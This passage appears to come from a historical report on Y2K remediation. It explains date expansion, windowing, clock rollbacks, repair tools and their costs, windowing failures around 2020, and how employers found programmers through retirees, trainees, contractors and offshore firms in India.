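This difference changes which checks are worth paying for. Suppose a check costs $100 and always finds the fault if there is one. At a failure rate of 2%, the check pays for itself if a failure would cost more than $5,000. At 0.001%, a failure would have to cost more than $10 million. An owner could justify checking almost any machine in a factory at the higher rate, but only equipment whose failure could kill people or shut down a large plant at the lower rate. BP Exploration had such equipment on its oil platforms. It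 told its consultants that one error they found there, which would have caused significant disruption, had justified the whole Y2K programme.

The 0.001% figure probably makes checking look less worthwhile than it was, because it counts chips, not whole devices. If a controller has 50 chips and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the controller's chance of failing is about one in 2,000. Kraft's rate was about seven times that. At either rate, it made sense to check safety equipment and main production lines, and to leave a machine alone if staff could restart it or work without it for a day.

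Owners could not have known at the start how rare the faults were, since only testing could show that. If they had shared more of their early results, they could have cut back the search sooner. Sharing also helped when somebody found a fault. After the leap-year error shut down the aluminium plant in Western Australia, staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about it in time to override their own system by hand. The 0.001% estimate came too late to save much work, because by the last quarter of 1999 most owners who intended to check their equipment had presumably already paid to do so.

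## Repairing the date code

Programmers had two main methods of repairing date code: date expansion, which adds the missing century digits to the data, and windowing, which leaves the data alone and makes each program work out the century. ADTmag's *Y2K* (2001), an article on testing costs written before the rollover, calls windowing the most common method for business applications. It was cheaper than expansion, but it works only for a limited number of years.

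### Date expansion

Suppose a bank's loan record is a five-digit account number followed by the loan date and the repayment date, with no spaces. For account 40217, with a loan made on 1 March 1997 and due on 1 March 2000, the record is 40217970301000301. The program finds each year by its position, subtracts 97 from 00 and gets a term of −97 years.

After expansion the record is 402171997030120000301. The program now subtracts 1997 from 2000 and gets 3, and the dates sort in the right order.

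The record has also grown from 17 characters to 21, and the repayment date begins at character 14 instead of character 12. An unrepaired program will still read characters 12 to 17 and get 012000, a date in month 20. Every program that uses the file therefore has to change at the same time, including programs that only need an item stored after the dates. Somebody also has to write a program to convert the existing records. It can't put 19 in front of every year, because the 00 in this record means 2000.

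Thomas considers expansion the best solution because it makes dates unambiguous, but companies that exchanged data had to coordinate the change across whole supply chains. Smith and colleagues rank it as the most expensive option. It needed more disk space, could slow programs down, and was usually impractical for archives. They also describe a variant that keeps the old date and adds a separate century indicator elsewhere in the record.

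### Windowing

In windowing, programmers choose a pivot year that the program uses to work out the century. With a pivot of 20, the program adds 2000 to two-digit years below 20 and 1900 to all others, so 19 becomes 2019 and 20 becomes 1920. The loan record stays as it was, but the program now interprets 97 as 1997 and 00 as 2000, so the loan again lasts three years.

Windowing required far fewer changes. ADTmag estimated that about 60 lines in every 1,000 of a typical program defined a date or calculated with one, but that programmers had to modify only about three of them. The files stayed the same, so a team could repair one program without touching the others.

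The team still has to find every place where the program compares, subtracts or sorts dates. An unchanged sorting routine, for example, will put 2000 before 1997. Thomas lists such oversights as one of windowing's main weaknesses.

A window also covers only 100 years. With a pivot of 20, a customer born in 1915 appears to have been born in 2015. No pivot would have helped Mary Bandar, the 104-year-old invited to join a class of four-year-olds, because no 100-year window contains both 1888 and 1992. The technology journalist Gary Flood pointed out in 1997 that insurers commonly held dates from three centuries and would have to convert their files.

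A sliding window moves forward every year, which postpones the expiry. In ADTmag's example, the window covers 1980 to 2079 in 1998, and 1981 to 2080 in 1999. But when the window moves, an old record marked "80" changes from meaning 1980 to meaning 2080. A sliding window is therefore safe only if the organisation deletes or converts records before the window moves past their dates.

Two windowed systems can also interpret the same two-digit year differently. Suppose a pension fund uses a pivot of 20 and sends an insurer the birth year "35", meaning 1935. The insurer uses a pivot of 50, so its system reads the year as 2035 and records a birth date decades in the future. The two systems disagree about every year from "20" to "49" and agree about the other 70, so a test that uses only those 70 will find nothing wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections* warned that two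 repaired systems could each pass their own tests and still be incompatible. To prevent this, companies had to agree on a pivot, or at least tell each other which one they used.

### Compression, bridges, replacement and clock changes

Programmers could also fit the century into the space the date already occupied. Two characters of storage can hold 65,536 different values, enough for a four-digit year if the program stores it as a binary number instead of as digits. Or they could divide the date's six digits differently, using one for the century, two for the year and three for the day of the year. The last day of 1999 is then 099365 and the next day is 100001, which sorts correctly. The record keeps its length, so nothing after the date moves. But as with expansion, the team has to convert the files and change every program that reads the dates. Smith and colleagues also warn that the extra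 conversions may slow the system down.

A bridge program translates dates as they pass between a file and a program that expects a different format. If a company has expanded its payroll file but not an old reporting program, a bridge can remove the century when the program reads a record and restore it when the program writes one. Flood describes Bridge 2000, an $80,000 product that applied a window whenever a program read or wrote data. Its maker, Viasoft, believed that 90% of its 900 client organisations were considering this approach, though a seller's estimate of its own market may be unreliable. Viasoft's marketing manager presented it mainly as a way to gain time.

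Replacing a system avoided repairing its code, but one replacement could lead to others. In CFO's *Testing the Code*, the head of North Carolina's Y2K office explains that a new version of a program might need a new version of Windows, which might need more memory. About 2% of the state's 100,000 PCs had start-up software that nobody could repair, and the state expected to replace them at about $1,800 each, or about $3.6 million in total. Large replacements could also fail. Thomas describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills after a badly managed replacement, ran out of money and had to be rescued by its state government.

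The quickest method was to set the clock back 28 years. The calendar repeats every 28 years within this period, so 2000 has the same weekdays and leap day as 1972. A machine that needed only the day of the week could run with the wrong year. A business system needed more work, because programmers had to subtract 28 years from every date that went in and add 28 to every date that came out. This amounted to a window from 1928 to 2027.

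The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem stated in its final report that most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks. The committee also acknowledged that little was known about other countries' systems, so "most" may be too strong. It added that a rollback let an organisation claim to be ready without solving the problem.

The table shows how each method would store 1 March 2000. The final column gives the last year that the method can handle.

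| Method | Stored date | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 000301 | 1999 |
| Expansion | 20000301 | 9999 |
| Windowing with a pivot of 20 | 000301 | 2019 |
| Century digit and day of the year | 100061 | 2899 |
| Dates moved back 28 years | 720301 | 2027 |

### How tools found the dates

Early scanning tools automated the word searches that programmers used in impact analysis, so they had the same weaknesses. A search for "date" finds UPDATE and CANDIDATE as well as BIRTH-DATE, and it misses any date field with an odd name. Stanford News' *Euro currency merger, 'Year 2000 problem' add to software labor demand* repeats a newspaper report of a programmer at an insurance company who found fields named after song lyrics, flowers, colleagues' sweethearts and members of the Beatles. The column in Communications of the ACM criticised the word lists as seemingly written for programmers who spoke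 only English and never misspelled a word.

According to ADTmag, a second generation of tools also traced dates from one variable to another. If a program copied BIRTH-DATE into a field called RINGO, the tool marked RINGO as a date too, along with any field that received its value from RINGO. The best tools could follow a date from one program into another. The tools then applied rules to change the code, whereas a programmer using a first-generation tool had to decide on each change.

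The newer tools could greatly shorten the list of lines to inspect. ADTmag's *Isuzu gets jump on Y2K threat* (2001), which also describes work done before the rollover, reports on a project at the Japanese carmaker's American arm. The project's tool flagged 0.14% of the lines, and a project member said that a team without a smart tool could be fixing 4.5%. In a system of a million lines, those rates amount to 1,400 and 45,000 lines. An Isuzu manager said that every tool they had looked at earlier left almost half the work to be done by hand.

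Tracing also had limits. A tool could analyse only languages for which it had a parser, the component that breaks code into its grammatical parts, and local versions of a language could need their own parsers. Smith and colleagues counted over 2,000 languages in legacy systems, while most tools handled common business languages such as COBOL. Dates could also be hidden in the job instructions that told a mainframe which programs to run. Six months after the rollover, Capers Jones wrote in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages* (2000) that there were still no proven methods for finding indirect dates and that much of the date repair work was still manual. Jones had spent years measuring software projects, so his account is informed, though he gives no figures for the share done by hand.

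### Did the price fall to pennies?

If tools did most of the repair, the work needed far fewer programmers than people had feared. Thomas gives the strongest version of this claim. He says that in 1996 estimates for repairing mainframe business software were $1 to $2 a line, and people expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, he says, it gradually fell to a few pennies because the tools became accurate and efficient.

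Most of the prices in other sources are estimates. QSM, a software-estimating firm, produced one by running a simulation of 1,000 trials to allow for uncertainty about productivity, pay and the amount of code that needed changing.

| Where the figure appears | Dollars per line | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1.10 | GartnerGroup's worldwide estimate |
| Smith and colleagues | 1.02 to 8.52 | Estimates for US military systems by type |
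| Flood | 1.30 in late 1997, 4.00 in early 2000 | Forecast by a market research firm |
| QSM | 1.09, with a range of 0.36 to 3.19 | Simulation |
| ADTmag | About 1.20 and falling | Isuzu's project while under way |
| Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem | 1.00 | A common rule of thumb |

The Isuzu figure is the only one from an actual project. It supports Thomas on which way the price moved, but not on the claim that it reached pennies. Suppliers did advertise such prices, and AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* calls some tool developers "crackpots" for claiming that they could repair code automatically at that cost. According to CFO, a tool that only checked repaired code cost the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney 5 to 12 cents a line.

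Thomas is probably describing the automatic conversion of COBOL rather than a whole project. Smith and colleagues estimated that finding the systems, analysing them and changing the code made up only about 30% of the work, while testing took at least half. If tools had made that 30% free, a project costing $1 a line would still have cost 70 cents. Tools could have cut the total to pennies only by removing most of the testing too. ADTmag argues that the most advanced tools could do this because they introduced fewer errors and tested the code during the repair, but it supports this with a model of the savings, not results from a finished project.

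The difference greatly affects how many programmers are needed. By the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's estimate, a medium-sized company with 12 million lines of code would need about 150 programmer-years of work. At $1 a line, the repair would cost $12 million, or $80,000 per programmer-year, which is a plausible cost of employing a programmer. At 5 cents a line, it would cost $600,000, enough for seven or eight programmer-years. If tools saved only the first 30% of the work, the company would still need about 105 programmer-years.

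Price per line is also a crude measure of the work. A repair firm told the journalist Adam Gifford that the number of lines was not much use for quoting a price. The amount of work depended more on the number of date variables, so the firm counted those first. A long program with few dates could be very cheap per line, so a company that advertised a low price may have had easy code.

### Errors introduced by the repairs

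A programmer who fixes a date can break something else. According to ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999), Jones calculated that repaired COBOL contained at least one defect for every 144 lines. Most were "bad fixes", not date faults that the team had missed. The figure covers programs still under repair in late 1998, so testing should have removed many of these defects before anyone used the programs.

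Forecasters expected errors to remain after testing. According to CFO, GartnerGroup expected 10 to 100 errors per 100,000 lines, counting both missed dates and new mistakes. ESJ's *Post-2000 Errors* (1999) describes an analysis by the estimating firm Galorath for a client with 44 million lines to repair. Galorath predicted more than 8,000 new defects, or about 18 per 100,000 lines, and expected the client to find only about 35% of them in the first year.

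ADTmag's forecast is the easiest to check because the article sets out each step. The article assumes that modifying three date lines in every 1,000 means adding or changing 48 lines, and that these contain 18 bugs. Three rounds of testing each remove 70% of the remaining bugs, leaving 5.4, then 1.6, then 0.5. The final figure is equivalent to 50 bugs per 100,000 lines, which is within GartnerGroup's range. The article puts the normal level in working software at 30 bugs per 1,000 lines, so the repairs would increase the number of bugs by less than 2%.

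These forecasts are closer to each other than the assumptions behind them are. ADTmag's 18 bugs come from three modified date lines, or six bugs per line. An executive at Reasoning, a company that inspected repaired code, told ESJ that even the best programmer makes three errors in every 100 modifications, which is 1/200 of that rate. Some of the gap comes from comparing an excellent programmer with an average one, but six bugs per repaired line is hard to believe. The people who supplied these figures tended to sell tools or services for finding the errors.

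Pratt & Whitney ran its checking tool on a small sample of 400 programs, some of them repaired and others left alone because they had no date dependencies. Of the repaired programs, 3% needed another change, and the head of the company's Y2K programme told CFO that every bug was minor. The tool found no errors in the programs that had been left alone. This is a good result, but the tool looked only for date errors, so it could have missed other damage done by the repairs. Pratt & Whitney had also finished its repairs ahead of schedule, and a company working in a hurry might have done worse.

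At least one faulty repair caused serious trouble. Thomas reports that a Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the rollover. The correction to that fix then left the Pentagon with very little data from five satellites for several days.

### When the windows close

A program with a pivot of 20 stops working properly when it handles dates in 2020. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* explains why such a pivot was tempting. Moving the cut-off by one year gives up a year at the start of the century in exchange for one more at the end, and the same trick works for 20 years.

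Several systems failed on or around 1 January 2020, and press reports blamed windowing. *New Scientist*, quoted in *The Pull of the Present* (2020), reported that thousands of cash registers from the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts because of a clock fault. The magazine also listed failures in the wrestling game WWE 2K20 and in Splunk, a program that companies use to search computer records for errors. It attributed the failures to cheap repairs programmers had made for Y2K.

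That explanation is doubtful for most of these cases. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* explains that the software recognised a two-digit year only if it began with 0, 1 or 9, so it accepted "19" and rejected "20". This rule has the same effect as a window that is too short, but it cannot have been a Y2K repair because Splunk was founded in 2003. Customers who did not install the correction in time had to load the affected data again, because the software could not correct the wrong dates afterwards.

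The wrestling game also came out after the 1990s, in 2019, though it might have contained older code. MCV's *WWE2K20 crashed at midnight on New Year's Eve* does not identify the cause, but reports that players could get back in by setting their consoles to a date in 2019 and that the publisher issued a fix within hours.

In New York, parking meters stopped accepting credit cards. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* reports that the city had to update 14,000 meters by hand, though drivers could still pay with coins or a phone app. The city's transport department, quoted by Sophos, said that the payment software "was configured to end" then. That could mean a date window or an expiry date that the supplier had set for some other reason. Of these four cases, Novitus is the most likely to involve an old Y2K repair, but the only evidence is a press account of a clock fault.

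Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many windowed systems were still in use, and the failures of 2020 cannot be used to estimate the number in 2026. Owners may have replaced many of these systems, and a working one gives no outward sign of its pivot until it handles a date that reaches it. ESJ's example pivots of 35 and 50 would fail on dates in 2035 and 2050, so a mortgage program with a pivot of 50 would already have failed in 2020, when it had to handle a 30-year loan ending in 2050.

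Two of the repairs will stop working on known dates. Any system that still moves dates back 28 years will have the original fault again on 1 January 2028, when its internal year changes from 99 to 00. The manual correction that Splunk published for its 2020 failure added only 2 to the list of accepted first digits, so any copy that still relies on it will reject "30" in 2030.

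## Retired programmers, trainees and the bidding for staff

Even with good tools, employers needed people who could read old code, judge what each date meant and test the result. Employers all had the same deadline, so they wanted these people at the same time, and several American forecasters expected the supply to run out.

### Forecasts of the shortage

A company could estimate how many programmers a repair needed by dividing its lines of code by the number of lines one programmer could get through in a month, and then by the months left. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology estimated that a medium-sized company with 12 million lines would need 50 programmers for about 36 months, which implies about 6,700 lines per programmer per month. At that rate, the same company would need 100 programmers if it started with 18 months left, and 150 if it started with 12. These figures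 are optimistic, because 150 people rarely share a software job as efficiently as 50.

DeBare (1998), in *Programmers in the Driver's Seat*, reported that experts expected American Y2K work to take 300,000 to 500,000 programmers, equivalent to about a quarter of the country's software workforce. Rendon (1997), in *Geezers 2000*, quoted a higher estimate from Bill Payson, who ran a job service for older programmers. Payson thought the work needed 600,000 programmers and that only 200,000 were on the job market.

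In a paper of April 1998, which survives in Jones and Bemer (1998), *Hidden, Encoded, and Encrypted Dates*, Capers Jones estimated that the United States was short of 732,560 software staff. He attributed 342,050 of that shortage to Y2K, 206,870 to the conversion of financial systems to the euro, and the rest to the ordinary backlog of software work.

Jones started from the number of people in each software occupation, not from lines of code. He estimated that number by scaling up from his own clients, then estimated how many more people each occupation needed. The number of extra staff is nearly always a round percentage of the existing staff, so he seems to have picked a percentage for each occupation. The table shows some of his figures, with the percentages calculated from them.

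| Occupation | Employed in the US | Extra needed for Y2K | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance programmers | 350,000 | 42,000 | 12% |
| Systems software engineers | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| Testing specialists | 125,000 | 43,750 | 35% |
| Software sales specialists | 105,000 | 12,600 | 12% |
| Embedded software engineers | 70,000 | 24,500 | 35% |
| All software occupations | About 2.4 million | 342,050 | 14% |

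Jones warned that his staff numbers had a large margin of error. Only 109,500 of his total of 342,050 were programmers, and the others included testers, managers, engineers and salespeople. He saw no reasonable way to fill so many jobs and thought the only likely solution was to put off large amounts of normal software work.

The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments and research laboratories, found no adequate basis for estimating the size of the staff shortage. A trade association had counted 346,000 unfilled American computing jobs, but few companies had answered its survey, and those with vacancies may have been more likely to reply. Federal figures showed pay in computing rising at about the same rate as in other professions, or only slightly faster, though a severe shortage should raise it faster than that. Private salary surveys showed faster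 growth. The Computing Research Association suggested that both could be right, because a fast-growing occupation takes on many beginners, who hold down average pay even while experienced people get large rises.

This fits Y2K fairly well, since employers wanted a particular kind of experience. The association itself accepted that COBOL programmers were in short-term demand.

GAO looked for the effects of a shortage inside the US government between May and August 1998. It found that 13 of 24 large agencies were worried about finding or keeping staff, most often programmers. But the evidence was "largely anecdotal", and agencies blamed staffing for delays to only six systems. The Defense Department, which had more mission-critical systems than any other agency in Allbritton's figures, reported no such worries. Agencies may have been reluctant to admit problems, and GAO did not check their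 reports, but delays to only six systems suggest local difficulties more than a general shortage.

### Retirees

Thomas Copfler retired from the National Finance Center in New Orleans at the end of 1997, aged 57, planning to build a house and grow blueberries. The center processed pay for 450,000 federal employees, and Copfler had built many of its programs. Nextgov's *Retired programmers lured back by Y2K work* (1998) reported that he returned in May 1998 at his old salary of $71,000 while also drawing his full pension. The man running the center's Y2K repairs had worked with him for 26 years.

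Unlike any other group of recruits, retirees who returned to their old employer already knew its systems, including anything nobody had written down, and could start almost at once. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) invited 200 recent retirees to apply for a few dozen temporary posts, and its Y2K director said they would not need training.

Copfler could keep both his salary and his pension because of a policy change two months earlier. The government normally reduced the pay of civilian retirees who came back, and the pensions of retired regular military officers. On 30 March 1998 Janice Lachance, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, declared Y2K an "unusual circumstance" that allowed agencies to waive these reductions. In *Staffing to Resolve the Year 2000 Computer Conversion*, Lachance (1998) promised to answer each agency's request by the next business day. The waivers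 covered only temporary Y2K computer jobs, the agency head had to approve each case, and the first waivers would expire by 31 March 2000.

By May at least eight agencies were looking for retirees to fill at least 365 positions. Three of the eight (Education, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration) were on GAO's list of agencies reporting no staffing problems that summer. They may have filled their posts by then, or wanted retirees for their knowledge rather than to make up a shortage.

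The Irish Times reported that several major European banks had also hired the original designers of their systems out of retirement, though it called this an extreme example.

Retirees who applied to employers who did not know them had a harder time. Payson's databank, Senior Staff 2000, held the details of more than 10,000 older people with experience of COBOL and similar languages. He told Nextgov that they had trouble finding jobs because they wanted to work part-time from home, while most employers wanted them full-time in the office. Datamation reported that many lived in places such as Miami and Phoenix and did not want to move, while much of the work was in cities like Chicago and Minneapolis. Only about a third wanted work for the money, so a higher salary would not have tempted most of them. Some also needed to refresh their skills, and Payson helped the University of California,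 Santa Cruz, develop a course for them.

Some employers preferred younger people. Lardner (1998), in *Too old to write code?*, described a 62-year-old with a 30-year career who had left the profession after failing to impress a series of young interviewers and returned only when he found Y2K contract work. Lardner also cited census data showing 17% unemployment among computing workers over 50, which critics used to argue that the shortage was a myth. That figure is hard to believe, because the Computing Research Association put unemployment across computing occupations at 1.6% or less in 1997, and Datamation counted just under 90,000 programmers and analysts aged 55 or over, or 4.8% of the total. If 17% of that age group had been out of work, they would have made up more than half of the unemployed in the field. The complaint about age may still be fair, but the 17% figure is weak evidence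 for it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many retired programmers came back to work on Y2K. In the popular image, they returned to rescue the systems they had written, and Thomas includes them in his account but gives no number. OPM's *FY 1999 Performance Report* mentions the waivers in its description of the agency's Y2K work, but not how many people agencies had rehired under them. The databank covered people who wanted work, and the figure of 365 was for posts that agencies hoped to fill.

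The available figures suggest that retirees could meet only a limited share of the demand for staff. Government Executive's *What You Should Know* (2003) shows that the federal government employed 2,832 rehired retirees in June 2001, in every kind of job. That was after Y2K, so the figure gives only a sense of scale. If employers had hired everyone in Payson's databank, they would have filled about 3% of the Y2K jobs in Jones's forecast. Jones believed that more than 100,000 American software workers had retired, many of them early during the layoffs of the late 1980s and early 1990s, but in 1998 he described employers as only starting to draw on them.

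Many of the COBOL programmers of 1999 were in mid-career and already had jobs. Lisa Donetti, who recruited for the Y2K consultancy Data Dimensions, told DeBare that most of the people she hired had 20 years' experience with mainframes, which would put many of them in their 40s. When New Jersey appealed for COBOL programmers in 2020, the blog Leancrew (2020) questioned the idea that only retired people had known the language. If only people near retirement had known it in 1999, the recruits of 2020 would have been in their 80s and 90s.

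### Trainees

Some employers also trained beginners. Keane, a consulting firm in Boston, trained 500 entry-level programmers in 1996, many of them former liberal arts students. In Maryland, the contractor OAO set up a COBOL course for inexperienced employees called "COBOL U," according to Capital News Service. Oregon's legislature approved training for clerical staff to do programming work after vacancy rates for Y2K staff reached 30% in some state agencies.

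Colleges were little help. According to Enterprise Systems Journal's *focus on* (1999), students wanted to learn newer languages such as Java, and fewer graduated each year with the skills that older business machines required. People were also reluctant to learn a language that might be useless again soon after 2000. One recruiter told The Irish Times that employers could overcome this reluctance by also offering to retrain applicants in other areas.

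Trainees could work full-time and move to where the jobs were, which many retirees would not do, but they took much longer to become useful. Jones estimated that retraining an engineer from another field for software work took from six months to more than 18 months, and that reaching full productivity took another year or so. On those figures, someone who started at the end of 1996 would be fully productive between mid-1998 and mid-1999. Someone who started a year later would be fully productive between mid-1999 and mid-2000, possibly after the rollover.

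Jones's estimate probably overstates the delay for Y2K because he was describing a whole new career. A beginner who only had to find dates in COBOL or run prepared tests could learn enough much sooner. Still, the estimate shows why Keane's timing mattered. Most companies had not yet set a Y2K budget in 1996, and a company that waited until a shortage was clear would have had little time to train anyone.

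### Staff moved from other work

Most of the people who worked on Y2K were probably existing employees rather than retirees or newcomers. D. Allen Young managed two Y2K projects in the United States and gathered the views of scores of other people. His *Reflection on Y2K* (2000) says that most employees were "drafted" from their normal jobs, and it mentions retirees in only one sentence.

Transferred employees knew their employer's current systems and business, and did not have to be recruited. When a company's programs lacked good documentation, its own experts were often the only people who could explain them. Young says such companies reluctantly took these experts off projects that earned money, sometimes for long periods.

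The main drawback of moving existing staff to Y2K was that their other work had to wait. Enterprise Systems Journal reported in June 1999 that companies using the AS/400, a mid-sized IBM business computer, had put aside existing and planned projects for Y2K and expected their own staff to return to them afterwards. Jones had thought reassigning staff was the most likely solution. By his figures, moving one software worker in seven to Y2K would have supplied as many people as the entire Y2K shortage he estimated. Their skills would not have matched the need exactly, because he expected testers to be scarcer than programmers, and a programmer may not make a good tester. But reassignment helps to explain how organisations could do the work without finding hundreds of thousands of new people.

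Small organisations, and those with little work to postpone, were limited in how many staff they could move to Y2K work. The office that ran computing for the White House staff told GAO that Y2K was severely straining its people, and that moving more of them would threaten support for everyday operations. Employers also had their existing staff work longer hours. Young recalls salaried employees putting their lives on hold, while contract programmers gladly took the extra pay. Jones warned that overtime was risky because programmers could easily find other jobs and would resign if they had to work too much of it.

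### Contractors

Contractors had experience of other Y2K projects, which few companies had in-house, and they could leave when the work was done. But they did not know the company's systems, so how soon they became useful depended on how well the company had documented those systems. Young found that companies planning to hand over most of the work to contractors soon realised this.

Jones estimated that outsourcing Y2K repairs often cost about twice as much as doing them in-house. The price also rose for those who waited. Washington Technology reported in September 1997 that Arizona was outsourcing about 40% of its Y2K work. The state paid contract workers $45 to $50 an hour, up to $15 more than a year earlier, and expected the rate to rise another $20 within the year. According to Young, some contract firms eventually stopped taking orders because they had enough work or could no longer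 finish in time.

Hiring a contractor also moved the problem of finding staff to another company. The Patent and Trademark Office lost three months on one important system because its contractor could not supply qualified people, and had to give the job to another firm. The State Department lost three months on a system when key contract staff left. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) reports a White House budget office official saying in December 1998 that agencies were "probably maxed out" with their current employees and contractors, and that any agency that wanted to meet the March deadline would probably have to hire or contract for more.

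To find those people, consulting firms recruited from the same groups as other employers, and some also used programmers from India. In October 1996 the repair company Viasoft said it had hired 50 people, would soon hire 50 more and was already using headhunters because advertisements no longer produced enough applicants, according to Washington Technology's *Who Will Fix the Year 2000 Problem?* It also had 75 freelancers, who had to sign contracts promising not to take what Viasoft taught them to another company.

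### Bidding for the same people

By spring 1998, American Y2K programmers were earning about $60 an hour, up from about $40, though some observers had expected $100 or more. The figures below come from different jobs, so they do not show a trend.

| Date and place | Pay or bonus | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 1996, United States | $120,000 to $200,000 a year for experienced Y2K managers, on three-year contracts | Washington Technology's *Who Will Fix the Year 2000 Problem?* |
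| September 1997, Texas | $5,000 a year for state programmers who stayed through May 2000 | Washington Technology |
| October 1997, Maryland | Salaries from about $60,000 at the contractor CTA | Capital News Service |
| Spring 1998, United States | $30,000 for Y2K staff who stayed at Prudential Securities until 31 January 2000 | DeBare |
| June 1998, US government | Up to 10% extra for whole groups of staff likely to leave, or 25% with OPM's approval | GAO |

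Higher pay could add to the workforce by bringing back someone like Copfler or persuading a graduate to learn COBOL, but much of the money went to people who were already doing the work. One bank lost a Y2K project manager of 21 years' standing to a firm that offered two and a half times her salary. She liked her employer but had children in college. Her move left the total number of Y2K managers unchanged.

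Suppose five companies have ten Y2K programmers each, and in one year each company loses two of them to poaching by the others. If newcomers need three months to learn their new employer's systems, the ten moves waste 30 of the year's 600 programmer-months. The companies still have only 50 programmers between them, and they probably end up paying all of them more.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, told GAO that its contractors were losing people to better-paying contractors and then charging higher hourly rates for their replacements. A Californian headhunter, speaking of Silicon Valley in general, told Lardner that much of the money paid for fashionable programming skills went on "stealing people" from other companies, and that this was making her rich.

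It is harder to show how much Y2K raised turnover. The Farm Service Agency lost 28 of its 403 computing staff in six months, or about 14% a year, though some of them may have retired. The Computing Research Association cites annual turnover of 15% to 19% among software workers in insurance, car-making and several other industries. The Agriculture Department reported the agency's losses as a concern, but they were no higher than normal for private companies at the time. Neither source gives a turnover rate from before Y2K for comparison.

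Bidding for programmers moves them to whoever can pay most, which can be useful if that employer's work is more urgent than the work they leave. State governments ran benefit payments and other services that many people relied on, but an official told Washington Technology that they could offer $60,000 to $80,000 at most, against six-figure salaries in private industry.

Employers therefore spent heavily on keeping the staff they had. A bonus paid only to employees who stayed, like the one at Prudential Securities, at least avoided the time lost when someone left halfway through a project. There are no figures on how well these bonuses worked. A recruiter told Enterprise Systems Journal that counter-offers were not usually effective once an employee had considered moving, so it was better to offer the money before a rival did.

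Jim Patterson, a programmer in Fresno, California, got a 30% rise in October 1997 when he left Data Dimensions for another consulting firm that also did Y2K work. He told DeBare that job security mattered more to him than the rise. Data Dimensions was working only on Y2K, and he could not see what he would do there after 2000.

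## Offshore and immigrant programmers

American companies could also send code abroad or bring programmers to the United States instead of poaching them from each other. In the paper preserved in Jones and Bemer, Capers Jones listed China, India, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine among the countries with many software staff. He wrote that American companies often chose India because its programmers spoke good English and their quality control was sometimes better than the American norm.

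India had mainframe programmers partly because of IBM, which dominated computing there until 1978, when it closed its Indian business rather than take local shareholders. Desai (2003), in *The Dynamics of the Indian Information Technology Industry*, says that IBM's exit left the country with a few thousand programmers who knew mainframes. From the late 1980s, American demand drew programmers abroad, and Indian software firms began hiring out their employees to American clients by the hour or day, a trade known as body-shopping. In 1988, work done on clients' premises made up 90% of India's software exports.

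Firms could also write software in India and export it on tapes or disks, but import duties made this uneconomic. Satellite links, which became available in 1992, let them send code in both directions. India also stopped requiring import licences for computers that year, so firms could buy the same machines as their clients. Some clients still needed convincing, so one supplier moved its team to a building across the road from the client, showed that the distance did no harm, and then moved the team to India. The share of Indian firms' export work done at clients' sites fell to 66% in 1995 and 56% in 2000, so more than half was still done there during the Y2K years.

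### How a repair job crossed the world

Suppose an American insurer wants a firm in Bangalore to repair a million lines of COBOL. The insurer's own staff list its systems, decide which to repair and choose a pivot year for windowing. They make these decisions themselves because the supplier does not know how much a failure would cost the business or which other systems must use the same pivot. They record their choices in a written specification, which might include the British Standards Institution's four rules for what counts as ready.

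The insurer then sends out a copy of the source code and keeps running the original. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, did something similar when contractors in the United States reviewed its code for date errors. The contractors had no access to the live systems and had to return or destroy every copy. GAO's *Computer Security* (1999) explains that the agency copied whole programs onto floppy disks and similar media and usually sent them by express mail. A firm in Bangalore could receive its copy by satellite instead.

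The programmers in Bangalore run the code through analysis tools. Infosys, one of India's largest software firms, had bought two such tools, Cobol Analyst and Revolve, according to its annual report (1999). At the rates ADTmag gave for a typical program, the team would check about 60,000 date lines and modify about 3,000. The team tests the modified code with made-up records and returns it with a log of the changes.

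Indian firms kept detailed records because so many of their staff left. Desai explains that the records let a colleague take over immediately if someone quit halfway through a job. Clients also looked for certificates showing that a supplier followed documented procedures. Infosys' *Form 20-F* (1999), a filing for American investors, reports that the company had reached the fourth of five levels on a scale developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Only 2% of the software companies assessed had done so.

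The insurer tests the returned code with real customer records and connected systems before putting it into use. A supplier could not easily do this from abroad, because it would need the confidential records and copies of all those systems. The insurer would also still have to answer to its customers and auditors if something went wrong. Meanwhile, its own programmers have to stop changing the original code, or somebody has to merge their changes with the repairs.

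Bangalore is 10 to 12 hours ahead of the United States, and Infosys told investors that this allowed work to continue around the clock. Desai doubts that the time difference made India the better location, because Indian firms kept doing so much of their work in America.

### Low wages and quick training

Infosys cites an estimate from Jones's company that average software pay in India was about 15% of the American level. By Desai's figures, an American programmer earned 5.1 times as much as an Indian one in 1995, while an American project leader earned 2.3 times as much. The gap was therefore widest for basic programming, which Y2K repairs needed in large quantities.

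The saving on a whole project was smaller, because testing made up at least half of the work. If the insurer sent everything up to the code changes to India (about 30% of the work, by Smith and colleagues' estimate) and paid 15% of American wages for it, the project's wage bill would fall by about a quarter. Sending half of the testing as well would bring the reduction to a little under half. Even these figures overstate the saving, because suppliers charged far more than they paid their staff. Wages were only about 21% of Indian software companies' income in 2000–01, and net profit was 23%.

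Desai considers the industry's main success to be turning new engineering graduates into reliable programmers within weeks. Firms recruited on campus, where students had already passed demanding entrance selection and had often taken some computing courses. The firms then gave recruits short training courses built around problems from the firms' own work. Infosys concentrated on the top 20% of engineering students and chose among them with tests and interviews.

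Infosys sold Y2K repair under the brand name In2000. It prepared reusable tools and training material for its branded services so that programmers could start quickly. A beginner who only had to repair dates to a fixed pattern did not need to know how to design a COBOL system. This may be why Indian firms needed only weeks to train programmers, far less than Jones allowed for retraining an engineer.

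### How much Y2K work India did

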